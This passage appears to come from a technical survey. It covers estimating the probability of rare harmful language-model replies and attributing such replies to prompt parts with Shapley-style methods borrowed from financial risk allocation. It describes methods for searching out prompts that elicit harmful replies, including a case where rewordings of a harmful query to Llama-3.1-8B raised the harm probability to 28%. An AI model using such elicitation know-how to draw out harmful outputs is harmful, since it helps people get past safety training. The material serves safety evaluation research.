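Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating probabilities far too small for plain sampling in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used small models with one, two or four layers that always chose the most likely token, so the only randomness was in the prompt. For eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of English words, they measured how often each model produced a particular next token by running about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind through it. They treated these measurements as the true probabilities, selected 256 tokens with values between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each method only about 65,000 model calls.

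Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for prompts that produce the token. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. One of these, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts, so $n$ prompts give $n^2$ artificial cases. The importance sampling methods were the most accurate, followed by quadratic logit decomposition.

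This ranking depends on how the test counts errors. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, Wu and Hilton's loss is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

The loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with curves fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark without this adjustment. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method, which moves activations towards the target token in steps, generally did best when the loss penalized over- and underestimates about equally. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when the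 loss penalized underestimates much more, so a developer who fears missing a catastrophic failure may prefer it.

Single tokens are a limited test because a developer could filter out a dangerous one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* instead estimates the probability of any harmful reply to a given prompt. It uses importance sampling, and its proposal is an altered model that produces harmful replies more often. Its estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does not need an altered model. It devotes more of the samples to partly written replies that seem likely to end in the rare event.

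Small changes in the wording of a query can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. For one harmful query to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability was about 1 in 8 million, but the most dangerous of 25 rewordings had a probability of 28%. Plain sampling can't confirm the first figure, but it did quickly produce harmful replies to the rewordings with the highest estimates. An attribution method that only deletes sentences could miss such a cause, because the rewordings ask for much the same thing.

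Other studies estimate the risk over a whole distribution of prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling over inputs to estimate error rates of roughly 0.1% to 0.01%, with a relative standard error of about 1%. Eshra and colleagues turn random numbers into 40-token prompts and raise the severity threshold in steps. At a threshold of 20,000 tokens, they estimated failure rates of 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.3% for GPT-5.4, using 3,700 and 1,900 model calls respectively. But these rates do not predict how often the models fail in ordinary use. Nemotron Nano 9B v2 failed on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary and on 0.93% of prompts built from another model's vocabulary.

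In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI instead took users' real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Over three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, although it usually did better when a rate had changed substantially. In its largest error, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of one behaviour when the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold difference. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

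### Forecasting a larger deployment

A test of 1,000 prompts is unlikely to include the most dangerous prompt in a million. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in the test. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Using extreme value theory, they assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C n^{-k},$$

and fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest values. Suppose $Q(100)$ is $e^{-20}$, or about 2 in a billion, and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $e^{-10}$, or about 5 in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in $n$ halves the exponent, so the forecast is 0.7% for one prompt in 10,000 and 8% for one in 100,000.

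Most of their tests on dangerous information used the probability of one fixed harmful reply, which takes only one model run per prompt. From 900 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. In a smaller test, they sampled replies and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

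Risk can also build up without any especially dangerous prompt. If a million prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, but assume future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The forecasts also don't show what the dangerous prompts contain, so they can't be used to find cases for attribution.

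### Attributing a reply to parts of the prompt

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, distinguish the estimation of rare events from the study of their structure. Attribution belongs to the second task. A common method, *ContextCite* (2024), measures how much the probability of a reply depends on each part of its context. *AttriBoT* (2024), which develops faster removal tests, describes the steps:

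1. Keep the model's original reply fixed.
2. Delete random sets of parts from the context.
3. For each altered context, compute the probability $p$ of the original reply and convert it to log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which parts are present. A penalty, called the lasso, sets many of its weights to zero.
5. Use each part's weight as its attribution.

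The linear model is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the language model. The penalty helps because a statement in a reply often depends on only a few sentences of the context. In one example, *ContextCite* used 32 altered contexts to explain a statement generated from a context of 98 sentences.

For rare replies, log-odds are almost the same as log-probabilities, so changes in log-odds show large probability ratios that differences in probability hide.

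| Sentences present | Probability of the reply | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000001 | −6 |
| A only | 0.00001 | −5 |
| B only | 0.00001 | −5 |
| Both | 0.01 | −2 |

Removing either sentence from the full prompt lowers the logarithm by 3. These effects sum to 6, but removing both sentences lowers it by only 4. The Shapley formula averages what each sentence adds when it comes first (1) and when it comes second (3). Each sentence gets 2, so the values sum to the correct total of 4. A linear surrogate fitted to all four prompts without a penalty also gives each sentence 2, but it can't represent the interaction, so every prediction is wrong by 0.5, or a factor of about three.

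The alternating sum used earlier for target Sobol' indices measures this interaction directly. Here it is −2 + 5 + 5 − 6 = 2, so each sentence contributes 1 by itself and the pair contributes another 2, which the Shapley formula splits equally. A prompt with 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, so testing them all takes a lot of computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) cites a method that provably recovers interactions if they are few and randomly located. Interactions between sentences written to work together may not be randomly located.

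Removal can also miss a cause. If two documents contain the same instruction, deleting one may change nothing because the other remains. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removal could identify where the claims in a reply came from, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on one of them. Removal shows whether the model needed a passage, but the model can often get the same answer from another passage or from memory. Shapley values help with duplicate passages because they include cases where the other copy is absent, but they can't help with memory because it isn't part of the prompt.

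Long conversations add another difficulty because an early message can influence a late action through the messages between them. *Tokengeist* traces influence back through these messages step by step. This improved ContextCite's results on every measure and every model tested, but each use of ContextCite took 64 model runs. For providers that do not reveal reply probabilities, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) offers an alternative that uses a small local surrogate, and its tests included GPT-4o Mini as a black box.

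### A procedure for one rare reply

An investigator can combine these methods to explain a severe reply:

1. Choose the event: the exact reply, or any reply that a grader would place in the same class.
2. Divide the prompt into parts, and decide whether to delete, mask or replace each one.
3. Compute the log-probability of the event for different combinations of parts.
4. Divide the change between the baseline and the full prompt. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, so exact Shapley values are feasible. With many more parts, use sampled orders or a sparse surrogate.
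5. Remove the highest-ranked parts, generate new replies and grade them. Do the same for some low-ranked parts as a comparison.

Attribution results can depend on whether the target is the exact reply or any equally harmful reply. If the reply repeats a name from the prompt, deleting the name makes that exact reply much less likely, even if the model would give an equally harmful reply without it. Attributing the exact reply therefore means partly explaining its wording.

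The probability of a class of replies is harder to compute, but importance sampling can reuse the original replies. Suppose the investigator draws $n$ replies $y_i$ from the full prompt $x$. For an altered prompt $x'$, the estimated probability of the severe class $C$ is

$$\hat P(C \mid x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{y_i \in C\}\,\frac{P(y_i \mid x')}{P(y_i \mid x)}.$$

If 10 of 1,000 replies are severe and each is a thousand times less likely under the altered prompt, the estimate is 0.00001. This estimate will usually be too low if the altered prompt produces severe replies with different wording. The likelihood ratios can also vary enormously for long replies, which is another reason to generate new replies in the last step.

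### Risk headings in company filings

Chen and Guo applied Shapley values to a language model's assessment of company risk. They gave GPT-5.2 the risk section of a company's annual report and asked for a score from 0 to 10. They treated each heading and all the text under it as one feature. The baseline was either an empty document or the previous year's text. They averaged the attributions over 30 runs.

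They also add several axioms based on financial knowledge. The main ones are:

- If a part never lowers the score, whatever the other parts are, its attribution is not negative.
- If new wording never lowers the score compared with the old wording, the part's attribution does not fall.
- If one part always raises the score at least as much as another does, its attribution is at least as large.

Chen and Guo prove that baseline Shapley values satisfy these axioms, essentially because they average changes in the score. In a sentence about company earnings, "strong" contributed 0.95 to a sentiment score and "stable" contributed 0.57. The axioms don't guarantee that the model behaves sensibly. If adding a description of a serious risk lowers the model's score, that description can have a negative attribution.

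The next table compares two banks under the same headings. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, shortly after the period its report covers.

| Heading | Silicon Valley Bank, 2022 | Wells Fargo, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.10 | 3.18 |
| Market, interest rates and liquidity | 2.96 | 2.40 |
| Operations and technology | 0.99 | 1.56 |
| Regulation and law | 1.10 | 2.04 |
| Strategy and external events | 0.64 | 0.69 |
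| Other | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The larger regulatory share for Wells Fargo fits its history of enforcement actions. The results for Silicon Valley Bank are less convincing. Chen and Guo say it collapsed mainly because of rising interest rates and deposit withdrawals, but credit risk has the largest attribution. Both banks received an average score of 10, the maximum, so the score did not distinguish the bank that failed from the one that didn't. GPT-5.2 may also have known about the collapse from its training data.

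For the shoe company Crocs, the baseline was the previous year's report. The score for the change in risk was 5.33, including 2.80 from financial and accounting risks after a debt-funded acquisition. Economic risks contributed −0.70, which makes sense because the pandemic had eased.

Headings whose attributions were far apart stayed in the same order across runs. Removing the highest-ranked headings changed the score more than removing the lowest-ranked ones. This supports the rankings, but it is a weak test because the Shapley values were computed using the same kind of removal and the same score.

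### Dividing a tail measure among prompt features

Chen and Guo divide the score of a single document. A search of arXiv found no study that divides a measure of a language model's worst outputs among prompt features. *SHARP* comes closest, but it uses its measure to compare models. The evidence for the separate steps varies.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Estimate the rate of severe replies | Tests on language models, against large samples or actual use |
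| Attribute a fixed reply to parts of its prompt | Tests on language models, mainly in tasks such as summarization and question answering |
| Divide a document's risk score among its sections | Three company filings |
| Attribute a rare class of severe replies | A combination of existing methods, without a test of the whole procedure |
| Divide a tail measure over many prompts | A transfer from finance and engineering |

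The last step would extend Chen's division of financial risk, or the target Shapley effects, to text. Financial models have the same features in every case, but two prompts rarely share a sentence. The analyst would need features that any prompt can have or lack, such as a role-playing instruction, a retrieved document or a long conversation history. The analyst would edit the prompts to match each combination of these features, re-estimate the tail measure each time, and then apply the Shapley formula to the estimates.

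Four such features have 16 combinations. If severe replies have a probability of about 0.0001, plain sampling needs roughly a million replies per combination for a 10% error, or 16 million in total. Methods that need 10 to 20 times fewer samples would reduce the total to between 0.8 and 1.6 million. Combinations where severe replies are rarer would need more samples, and every reply needs grading. Editing the prompts also introduces error, because adding or removing a role-playing instruction usually changes the rest of the prompt's wording, which alone can change the probability of harm by orders of magnitude.

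## When the answer is unique and when it is a choice

In the three-feature model, the complete divisions of tail severity in earlier sections give the nuisance feature $x_1$ between 0 and 8.33 points. Yet several of the methods each have a theorem proving that the method is the only acceptable rule under its assumptions. The theorems don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about what to divide and how features can be absent.

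Once an analyst has listed the features and assigned a value to every set of them, Shapley's theorem allows only one way to divide the credit among them. The theorem doesn't determine which features to list, which tail quantity to use or what should replace an absent feature.

The theorem also depends on all four of its properties. Without symmetry, which requires equal treatment of interchangeable features, an analyst could always add the features in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$. For expected shortfall with a zero baseline, this gives 10, 0 and 95, which assigns $x_3$ alone the damage that requires both faults. Sundararajan and Najmi use a fixed order in the same way to refute Lundberg and Lee's claim that symmetry is redundant in a related set of axioms.

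### Conditional and interventional removal

The methods so far remove features in two ways. Conditional removal uses the model's expected output given only the remaining features, while interventional removal replaces the absent features without regard to the rest and reruns the model. Both define a value function, so Shapley's theorem applies to both, but they can give different results when features are dependent.

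Suppose again that a warning light comes on exactly when $x_2 = 1$, and that the model's output does not depend on the light. For the row $(10,1,1)$ with the light on, the SHAP values are as follows.

| Feature | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 5 | 5 |
| $x_2$ | 18 | 49.5 |
| $x_3$ | 63 | 49.5 |
| Warning light | 18 | 0 |
| Sum | 104 | 104 |

Sundararajan and Najmi trace such disagreements to people reading Shapley's properties as properties of the model, when they are properties of the value function. The warning light, for example, is a dummy in the model but not in the conditional value function. Conditional attributions can also fail to be linear in the model, and raising an input can lower its attribution even when raising it can only increase the model's output.

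In a test on 442 diabetes patients, Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model that used only three of ten features. Conditional removal, estimated from the training data, still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. The method was also extremely sensitive to noise. If every value in a patient's record is unique, knowing any one value identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole attribution. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. Pooling similar patients helps, but the attributions then depend on how similar patients must be to be pooled. This is a particular problem for tail cases, which often have few close neighbours in the data.

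A fixed baseline avoids these problems. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, for a given baseline, Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy the usual properties for the model itself, don't depend on the units of measurement, and never fall for a feature when its value rises in a model that can only increase with it. Replacing the last condition with proportionality makes integrated gradients the only solution. Proportionality requires that, when a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, the attributions be proportional to the features' values.

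For the model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the input $(5, 1)$, integrated gradients give 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1. Shapley values give 170 and 46. Both pairs sum to 216, so the choice between them depends on which extra condition the analyst finds more convincing.

Neither theorem determines the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi see this freedom as useful. To explain a refused loan, for example, an analyst can choose a baseline with the applicant's age, so that the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. They concede that sometimes there is no compelling reason to prefer one baseline, and suggest averaging over several.

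### Two complete divisions of 99 points

Attributions can differ even when the total, baseline and division rule are the same. In the three-feature model, for example, let the total be the 99 points by which expected shortfall exceeds the mean, and let the baseline be the average inputs $(5, 0.1, 0.1)$. Because the features are independent and the model only adds and multiplies them, setting the absent ones to their averages gives the same prediction as averaging over them. Conditional and interventional removal therefore agree.

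The analyst must still choose which cases to average these predictions over. Tail-averaged SHAP uses the full model's worst 1% of cases for every set of features, while Chen's method finds the worst 1% separately for each set.

| Features that vary | Average over the full model's worst 1% | Average over the set's own worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| $x_1$ | 6 | 11 |
| $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone | 15 | 15 |
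| $x_1$ and one fault | 15 | 20 |
| Both faults | 105 | 105 |
| All three | 105 | 105 |

In the middle column, $x_1$ never adds anything, so the Shapley values are 0, 49.5 and 49.5. In the last column, $x_1$ adds 5 in the four orders where it doesn't come last and nothing in the other two. Its Shapley value is 20/6, or 3.33, and each fault gets 47.83. Both sets of attributions sum to 99 and satisfy every condition in Shapley's theorem for their own value function, so the theorem gives no basis for choosing between 0 and 3.33.

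### Why Euler allocation has its own theorems

For portfolios, where the total loss is a sum, several axiomatic arguments favour Euler allocation over Shapley values. Tasche's argument, described earlier, requires the shares to correctly indicate which components are worth expanding slightly. Kalkbrener (2005), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Capital Allocation*, uses different axioms and shows that an allocation satisfying them exists only if the risk measure is subadditive and scales with portfolio size, and is then unique. The central axiom is that no component's share may exceed the risk of that component on its own. Shapley values also satisfy this axiom, so the more technical axioms are needed to exclude them.

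Denault (2001) uses game theory to derive the Aumann–Shapley value in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*. This value equals the Euler allocation when losses are summed and the risk measure scales with size. Denault requires that no group of business units be better off leaving the bank, even if some leave only in part.

In the three-feature model, the Shapley shares can assign a group more than its own expected shortfall when groups may include part of a component. The Shapley shares are 7.5 for $x_1$ and 97.5 for the product term, and the Euler shares are 5 and 100. A group with all of $x_1$ and 90% of the product term has an expected shortfall of 5 + 90 = 95. Its Shapley shares sum to 7.5 + 87.75 = 95.25, which exceeds 95, and its Euler shares sum to exactly 95. If $x_1$'s share were below 5, a group with all of the product term and only part of $x_1$ would also be assigned more than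 its expected shortfall. The Euler shares are the only ones that assign no such group more than its expected shortfall.

Shapley's rule leaves out these groups because each component is either fully present or absent. In *A generalization of the Aumann-Shapley value for risk capital allocation problems*, Boonen, De Waegenaere and Norde (2019) connect the two rules by letting components join in steps. They average the added risk over all sequences of steps, then make the steps smaller. In the example, the share of $x_1$ falls as follows.

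| Equal pieces per component | Share of $x_1$ | Share of the product term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley) | 7.5 | 97.5 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 98.33 |
| 10 | 5.45 | 99.55 |
| Limit (Euler) | 5 | 100 |

The share falls because $x_1$ adds risk at the higher rate only before the first piece of the product term arrives. With smaller pieces, less of $x_1$ usually comes before then.

Euler allocation doesn't guarantee the kind of symmetry that Shapley's theorem requires. In *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations, and the gradient allocation principle*, Buch and Dorfleitner discuss the symmetry condition in Denault's axioms, which says that two components must get equal shares if they add the same risk to every group of whole components. They prove that Euler allocation satisfies this condition in general only if the risk measure is linear, which means that diversification doesn't lower the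 measured risk.

For example, suppose a new component replaces the product term, with a loss of 20 when both faults occur and a guaranteed gain of 10 in every case. The new component and $x_1$ each have an expected shortfall of 10 alone, and together they have 15. Symmetry therefore requires shares of 7.5 each. But the worst 1% of cases are still the double faults, where the average loss is 5 from $x_1$ and 10 from the new component, so the Euler shares are 5 and 10.

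Adding axioms doesn't necessarily help. Guan, Tsanakas and Wang (2022) prove that a set of plausible conditions leaves only a trivial allocation based on the mean. One condition prevents the risk assigned to one business line from rising when the bank reduces its exposure to another. This condition is questionable when the other line is a hedge, since removing a hedge can make the remaining lines more dangerous.

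The argument from partial departure also has little force for faults, which can't be partly present.

### Ties

Even a single rule can have many valid answers. Sui gives the example of capital $K = \max(w_1, w_2)$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the sizes of two trades and both equal 1. This is also the 97.5% expected shortfall of two equally likely scenarios, one losing $w_1$ and the other losing $w_2$.

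If the first trade grows slightly, capital grows by the same amount. If it shrinks slightly, capital stays at 1 because the second trade is now larger. The derivative therefore doesn't exist, and the Euler shares aren't unique. Every division on the segment from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ is a valid marginal division and sums to 1. Removing either trade alone doesn't reduce capital, because the other still requires the full amount.

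An equal split is a convention, even though the Shapley formula also produces it. That formula averages over both orders, and each trade adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. For ties in general, Boonen and colleagues average the allocations of nearby portfolios where the derivative exists. Sui instead reports the ends of the range of valid divisions.

When a calculation has several ties, resolving each one separately can give a wrong division. For example, if capital is $\max(w_1,w_2) + \min(w_1,w_2)$, it always equals $w_1 + w_2$, so the correct division at $(1,1)$ is 1 each. Software that resolves each tie separately could credit both the maximum and the minimum to the first trade and return $(2,0)$. This sums to the correct total, but no small change in the portfolio makes the first trade both the larger and the smaller one. Sui's method tests whether one small change could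 produce all the tie-breaking choices at once.

Ties are common when a grader scores severity on a short scale. Suppose 4 of 1,000 outputs score 5 and 30 score 4. The worst ten must include six of the 30, and any six give the same expected shortfall. But the 30 outputs can have different causes, so the average of the SHAP values depends on which six the software picks. Weighting all 30 equally removes this dependence, but it is again a convention.

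### Splitting a feature

The attribution also depends on how we list the features. In Haghighat and Janzing's AND gate, failure requires both a rare cause with probability $10^{-9}$ and a common condition with probability 0.1. The rare cause has a Shapley share of about 0.55. They point out that this share changes if we describe the common condition as two separate conditions, even though the system is the same.

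Let the two new conditions be independent and have probability $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.316, each. The rare cause raises the probability of failure by about 0.1 if it comes first, 0.316 if it comes second and 1 if it comes last. These positions are equally likely, so its share is

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.316 + 1}{3} \approx 0.47.$$

The common condition's combined share rises from 0.45 to 0.53, which makes it appear more important than the rare cause. If we keep dividing the common condition into more conditions of equal probability, the rare cause's share falls towards 0.39.

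The rare cause's logarithmic score stays at 0.9 when we relabel the other conditions. The score depends only on the overall probability of failure and the probability of failure given the rare cause, and relabeling doesn't change either one.

Banks have the same problem when they allocate risk to both departments and the desks within them. Scaringi and Bianchetti note that a department's Shapley share generally differs from the sum of its desks' shares, and propose ways to make the two match. In the three-feature model, the faults' combined share is 97.5 when they are treated as one feature and 96.67 when they are treated as two. An analyst can scale the separate shares up to 48.75 each, or replace the combined share with 96.67. Euler shares of a sum don't need this correction, because a department's average tail loss is the sum of its desks' average tail losses.

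### Separating the choices

The three-feature model makes it possible to change one choice at a time. Each row of the next table divides either the expected shortfall of 105 or its excess of 99 over the mean among the features, depending on the baseline.

| Worst cases | Baseline | Division rule | $x_1$ | Each fault | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's | Zero | Shapley or integrated gradients | 5 | 50 | 105 |
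| Full model's | Average inputs | Shapley or integrated gradients | 0 | 49.5 | 99 |
| Each set's own | Zero | Shapley | 8.33 | 48.33 | 105 |
| Each set's own | Average inputs | Shapley | 3.33 | 47.83 | 99 |
| Each scale's own | Zero | Aumann–Shapley | 5.5 | 49.75 | 105 |
| Each scale's own | Average inputs | Aumann–Shapley | 0 | 49.5 | 99 |

With Shapley values, changing the baseline from zero to the average inputs lowers the attribution of $x_1$ by 5, the average value of $x_1$. Finding the worst cases again for each set raises the attribution by 3.33. The division rule makes no difference when the worst cases are fixed, but replacing Shapley with Aumann–Shapley lowers the attribution of $x_1$ by about 3 when they are not.

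Changing the question has a much larger effect.

| Question | $x_1$ | Each fault |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the feature move an output on average? (mean absolute SHAP) | 5 | 1.8 |
| What share does it have in whether an output exceeds 50? | 0 | 0.5 |
| What share does it have in how severe outputs above 50 are? | 1 | 0 |
| How much does expected shortfall fall if we hold the feature at zero? | 5 | 95 |

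### Axioms, questions or a range

Some researchers use axioms to choose an attribution. This works well when the axioms describe a decision someone will actually make, as Tasche's condition does for a bank adjusting its positions. It is less convincing when the axioms express only a general idea of fairness, because Shapley's symmetry and Denault's partial departures both sound fair but lead to different shares.

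Sui argues that the question must come first, because "the questions have different true answers". In one example, a bank's capital is the larger of today's risk and 1.5 times the average of yesterday's and today's. Yesterday's risk was 3 and today's is 1, so capital is 3. Yesterday's positions account for 2.25 of that, so closing today's positions would save only 0.75, even though an accounting rule may assign all 3 to the trade that is still open. On 14 larger simulated portfolios, past positions accounted for between 21% and 99% of capital, with a median of 61%.

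Scaringi and Bianchetti prefer Shapley values partly for practical reasons, such as simplicity and the amount of computation required. This is reasonable for a bank that needs one set of figures, but it doesn't make the other sets wrong.

Stating the question settles most of the choices, but some can remain, such as the baseline or the treatment of ties. An analyst with no good reason to prefer one option should report the results for all the defensible ones. For the complete divisions in the table, the results range from 0 to 8.33 for $x_1$ and from 47.83 to 50 for each fault. Unlike confidence intervals, these ranges do not account for sampling error, and more data will not narrow them.

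The two faults dominate the attribution whichever baseline, set of worst cases and division rule we use. But $x_1$ gets 0 when we explain what sets the worst outputs apart, and 5 when we explain what they consist of.

The ranking of the faults also depends on how the attribution is computed. Suppose $x_2$ occurs with probability 0.2 and $x_3$ with probability 0.05, so that double faults are as common as before. With a zero baseline, each fault still has a Shapley value of 48.33. With the average inputs as the baseline, $x_2$ gets 40.33 and the rarer $x_3$ gets 55.33. Tail-averaged SHAP gives 42 and 57. Repairing either fault would lower expected shortfall by the same amount, so these last figures are not a reason to repair $x_3$ first.

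## Testing whether an attribution is faithful to the model

Most of the attributions compared in the last section sum to the right total by construction, so checking the sum can reveal little besides coding mistakes. Faithfulness is a stronger requirement. When someone changes the inputs as an attribution describes, the model's output must change as the attribution implies.

### Correct totals, wrong shares

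Sui gives an example from banking, where a formula turns a bank's trades into the capital it must hold. One part of the formula is a surcharge for "amber" trading desks, whose risk models did only moderately well in a regulatory test:

$$H = k\,(B - J), \qquad k = \frac{U}{2V}.$$

$B$ is the capital under a standard formula, and $J$ is the lower capital under the bank's own models. $U$ is a sum over the amber desks, and $V$ is the same sum over the amber and green desks. Suppose an amber desk and a green desk each hold one trade of size 1. Then $U = 1$, $V = 2$ and $k = 0.25$. If $B - J$ is 80, the surcharge is 20.

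Growing the amber trade raises $k$, and growing the green trade lowers it by the same amount. The true marginal shares therefore include +10 for the amber trade and −10 for the green one. If software leaves out both terms, the shares still sum to 20, but they no longer predict what happens when either trade grows.

Sui therefore records separately whether an attribution adds up and whether it is a true marginal. The method also distinguishes five questions:

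1. How does capital change if a trade grows slightly?
2. How does it change if the bank removes the trade?
3. How should the bank charge today's capital to today's trades?
4. Which past and present positions produced the capital?
5. Which of several possible hedges lowers capital most?

Only the answers to questions 3 and 4 always add up to the capital. The benchmark had 18 simulated portfolios of 96 trades each. On the 14 portfolios where the derivative exists, a sensitivity to today's trades misses the capital tied to past positions, which is usually more than half of the total. None of the seven established methods answered questions 2, 4 or 5, so each answered at most two of the five. Shapley values answered none, because the formula divides by zero for at least 14 of the 96 trades when each is evaluated alone.

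Sui's own calculation defines the correct answer for most of the benchmark's questions, so the benchmark is better evidence about the other methods' coverage than about Sui's accuracy. The main independent check of the attributions covered 36 small portfolios with ties.

A neural network's attributions can also add up without being faithful to the model, since adding 10 to one feature's attribution and subtracting 10 from another's preserves completeness whatever the model does. But Sui's marginal shares add up only because capital doubles when every past and present position doubles. A ReLU network without biases scales the same way, but most networks have biases, so their gradient shares generally don't sum to the output. Many network features also have no natural zero, unlike a bank's positions.

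### Removal confirms importance, not shares

A common test of an attribution is to remove features and measure how much the output changes. In the three-feature model, the reductions in expected shortfall found earlier (5, 95 and 95) sum to 195, but the total to divide is only 105 points.

The test confirms that the faults matter more than the nuisance. It doesn't show whether the right division is 8.33, 48.33 and 48.33; 5, 50 and 50; or 1, 52 and 52, because all three give the same ranking. Scaling the reductions down to the correct total gives 2.7, 51.2 and 51.2, but there is no particular reason to prefer that division either.

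An analyst can still check shares against the rule that defines them. The Shapley shares of expected shortfall depend on eight numbers, one for each set of features that varies, and the analyst can re-estimate each number from new data. If all eight new estimates agree with the originals, the shares are correct Shapley shares. No experiment on the model can settle whether Shapley shares are what the reader needs.

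### Inputs the model never saw

Removing a feature means replacing its value, which may produce an input that could never occur. Suppose a safety device in the three-feature system prevents the two faults from occurring together, so the worst real output is 10. If an analyst redraws each feature independently, about 1% of the altered inputs contain both faults, and their expected shortfall is 105, so the analyst would be explaining extreme outputs that can't occur.

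Chen's method with a zero baseline avoids this problem here because it only switches faults off. Zero isn't always a safe baseline, though, because it can create unrealistic inputs, such as a patient with a blood pressure of zero in a medical model.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, studied the effect of impossible inputs in a model with two features. One feature, $z$, follows a standard normal distribution. The other, $s$, is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With one choice of coefficients, the output is $z + 2zs$, which has a slope of 1 below zero and 3 above. A decision tree can reproduce this function on every possible input, but it behaves differently on impossible ones, such as a negative $z$ with $s = 1$. For the input $z = -2$, $s = 0$, Rozenfeld's formulas give these attributions:

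| Model | Output | Attribution of $z$ | Attribution of $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | −2 | −3.40 | +0.60 |
| Decision tree | −2 | −1.70 | −1.10 |

The two models give the same output for every input that can occur, yet $s$ raises the output according to one explanation and lowers it according to the other. The explanations differ only because the models give different outputs for inputs that never occur.

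Rozenfeld also examined a model of French motor insurance claims. Most drivers over 35 have a penalty score near 50, the best possible, while drivers aged 18 to 23 tend to have scores near 100. Ordinary replacement, which ignores age, therefore creates many 18-year-olds with scores near 50. Rozenfeld instead takes replacement values only from drivers of the same age. The analyst then has to use outside knowledge to decide which feature to credit for differences between ages.

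#### The cost of realistic replacements

The more general remedy is conditional removal, which replaces the removed features with values that fit the remaining ones. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) compared many ways to do this in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. They recommend fitting a standard probability distribution if one describes the data well, and otherwise using a generative model or a regression similar in form to the model under study.

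All these methods need an estimate for every set of features, which means 256 sets for eight features and 16,384 for fourteen. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) reduces the computing time with TabPFN, a network that can make predictions from a new table of data without further training. On an abalone dataset with eight features, TabPFN took about 4 minutes and the previous best method took about 12 hours. With fourteen features, it took three days instead of 35. TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the older methods on ordinary processors, so the times are only roughly comparable.

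The abalone measurements are highly correlated, and a method that assumed independence had about eight times TabPFN's error. But TabPFN did less well on models with jumps. Olsen and Christensen call it slightly worse than tree-based methods there, but on a wine dataset its error was between 0.129 and 0.145, compared with 0.071 for a random forest and 0.145 for assuming independence.

These tests measured errors in average predictions, so they don't show how well the methods work in the tail. Regression methods such as TabPFN, as used here, estimate a conditional mean. That is enough for the probability of crossing a threshold, which is the mean of a yes-or-no variable, but expected shortfall requires draws from the conditional distribution. Generative methods provide those draws, but they are least reliable where the data contain few similar cases.

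### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Even with realistic replacements, people can draw the wrong conclusion from an attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a broad class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, an attribution may contain no information about how the model responds to small changes to an input.

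The theorem covers methods that are linear as well as complete, with the total measured from the average output over a baseline distribution. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. There are two further assumptions:

- The feature is continuous, and some baseline values lie outside the neighbourhood of interest.
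- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition when the behaviour inside is also piecewise linear.

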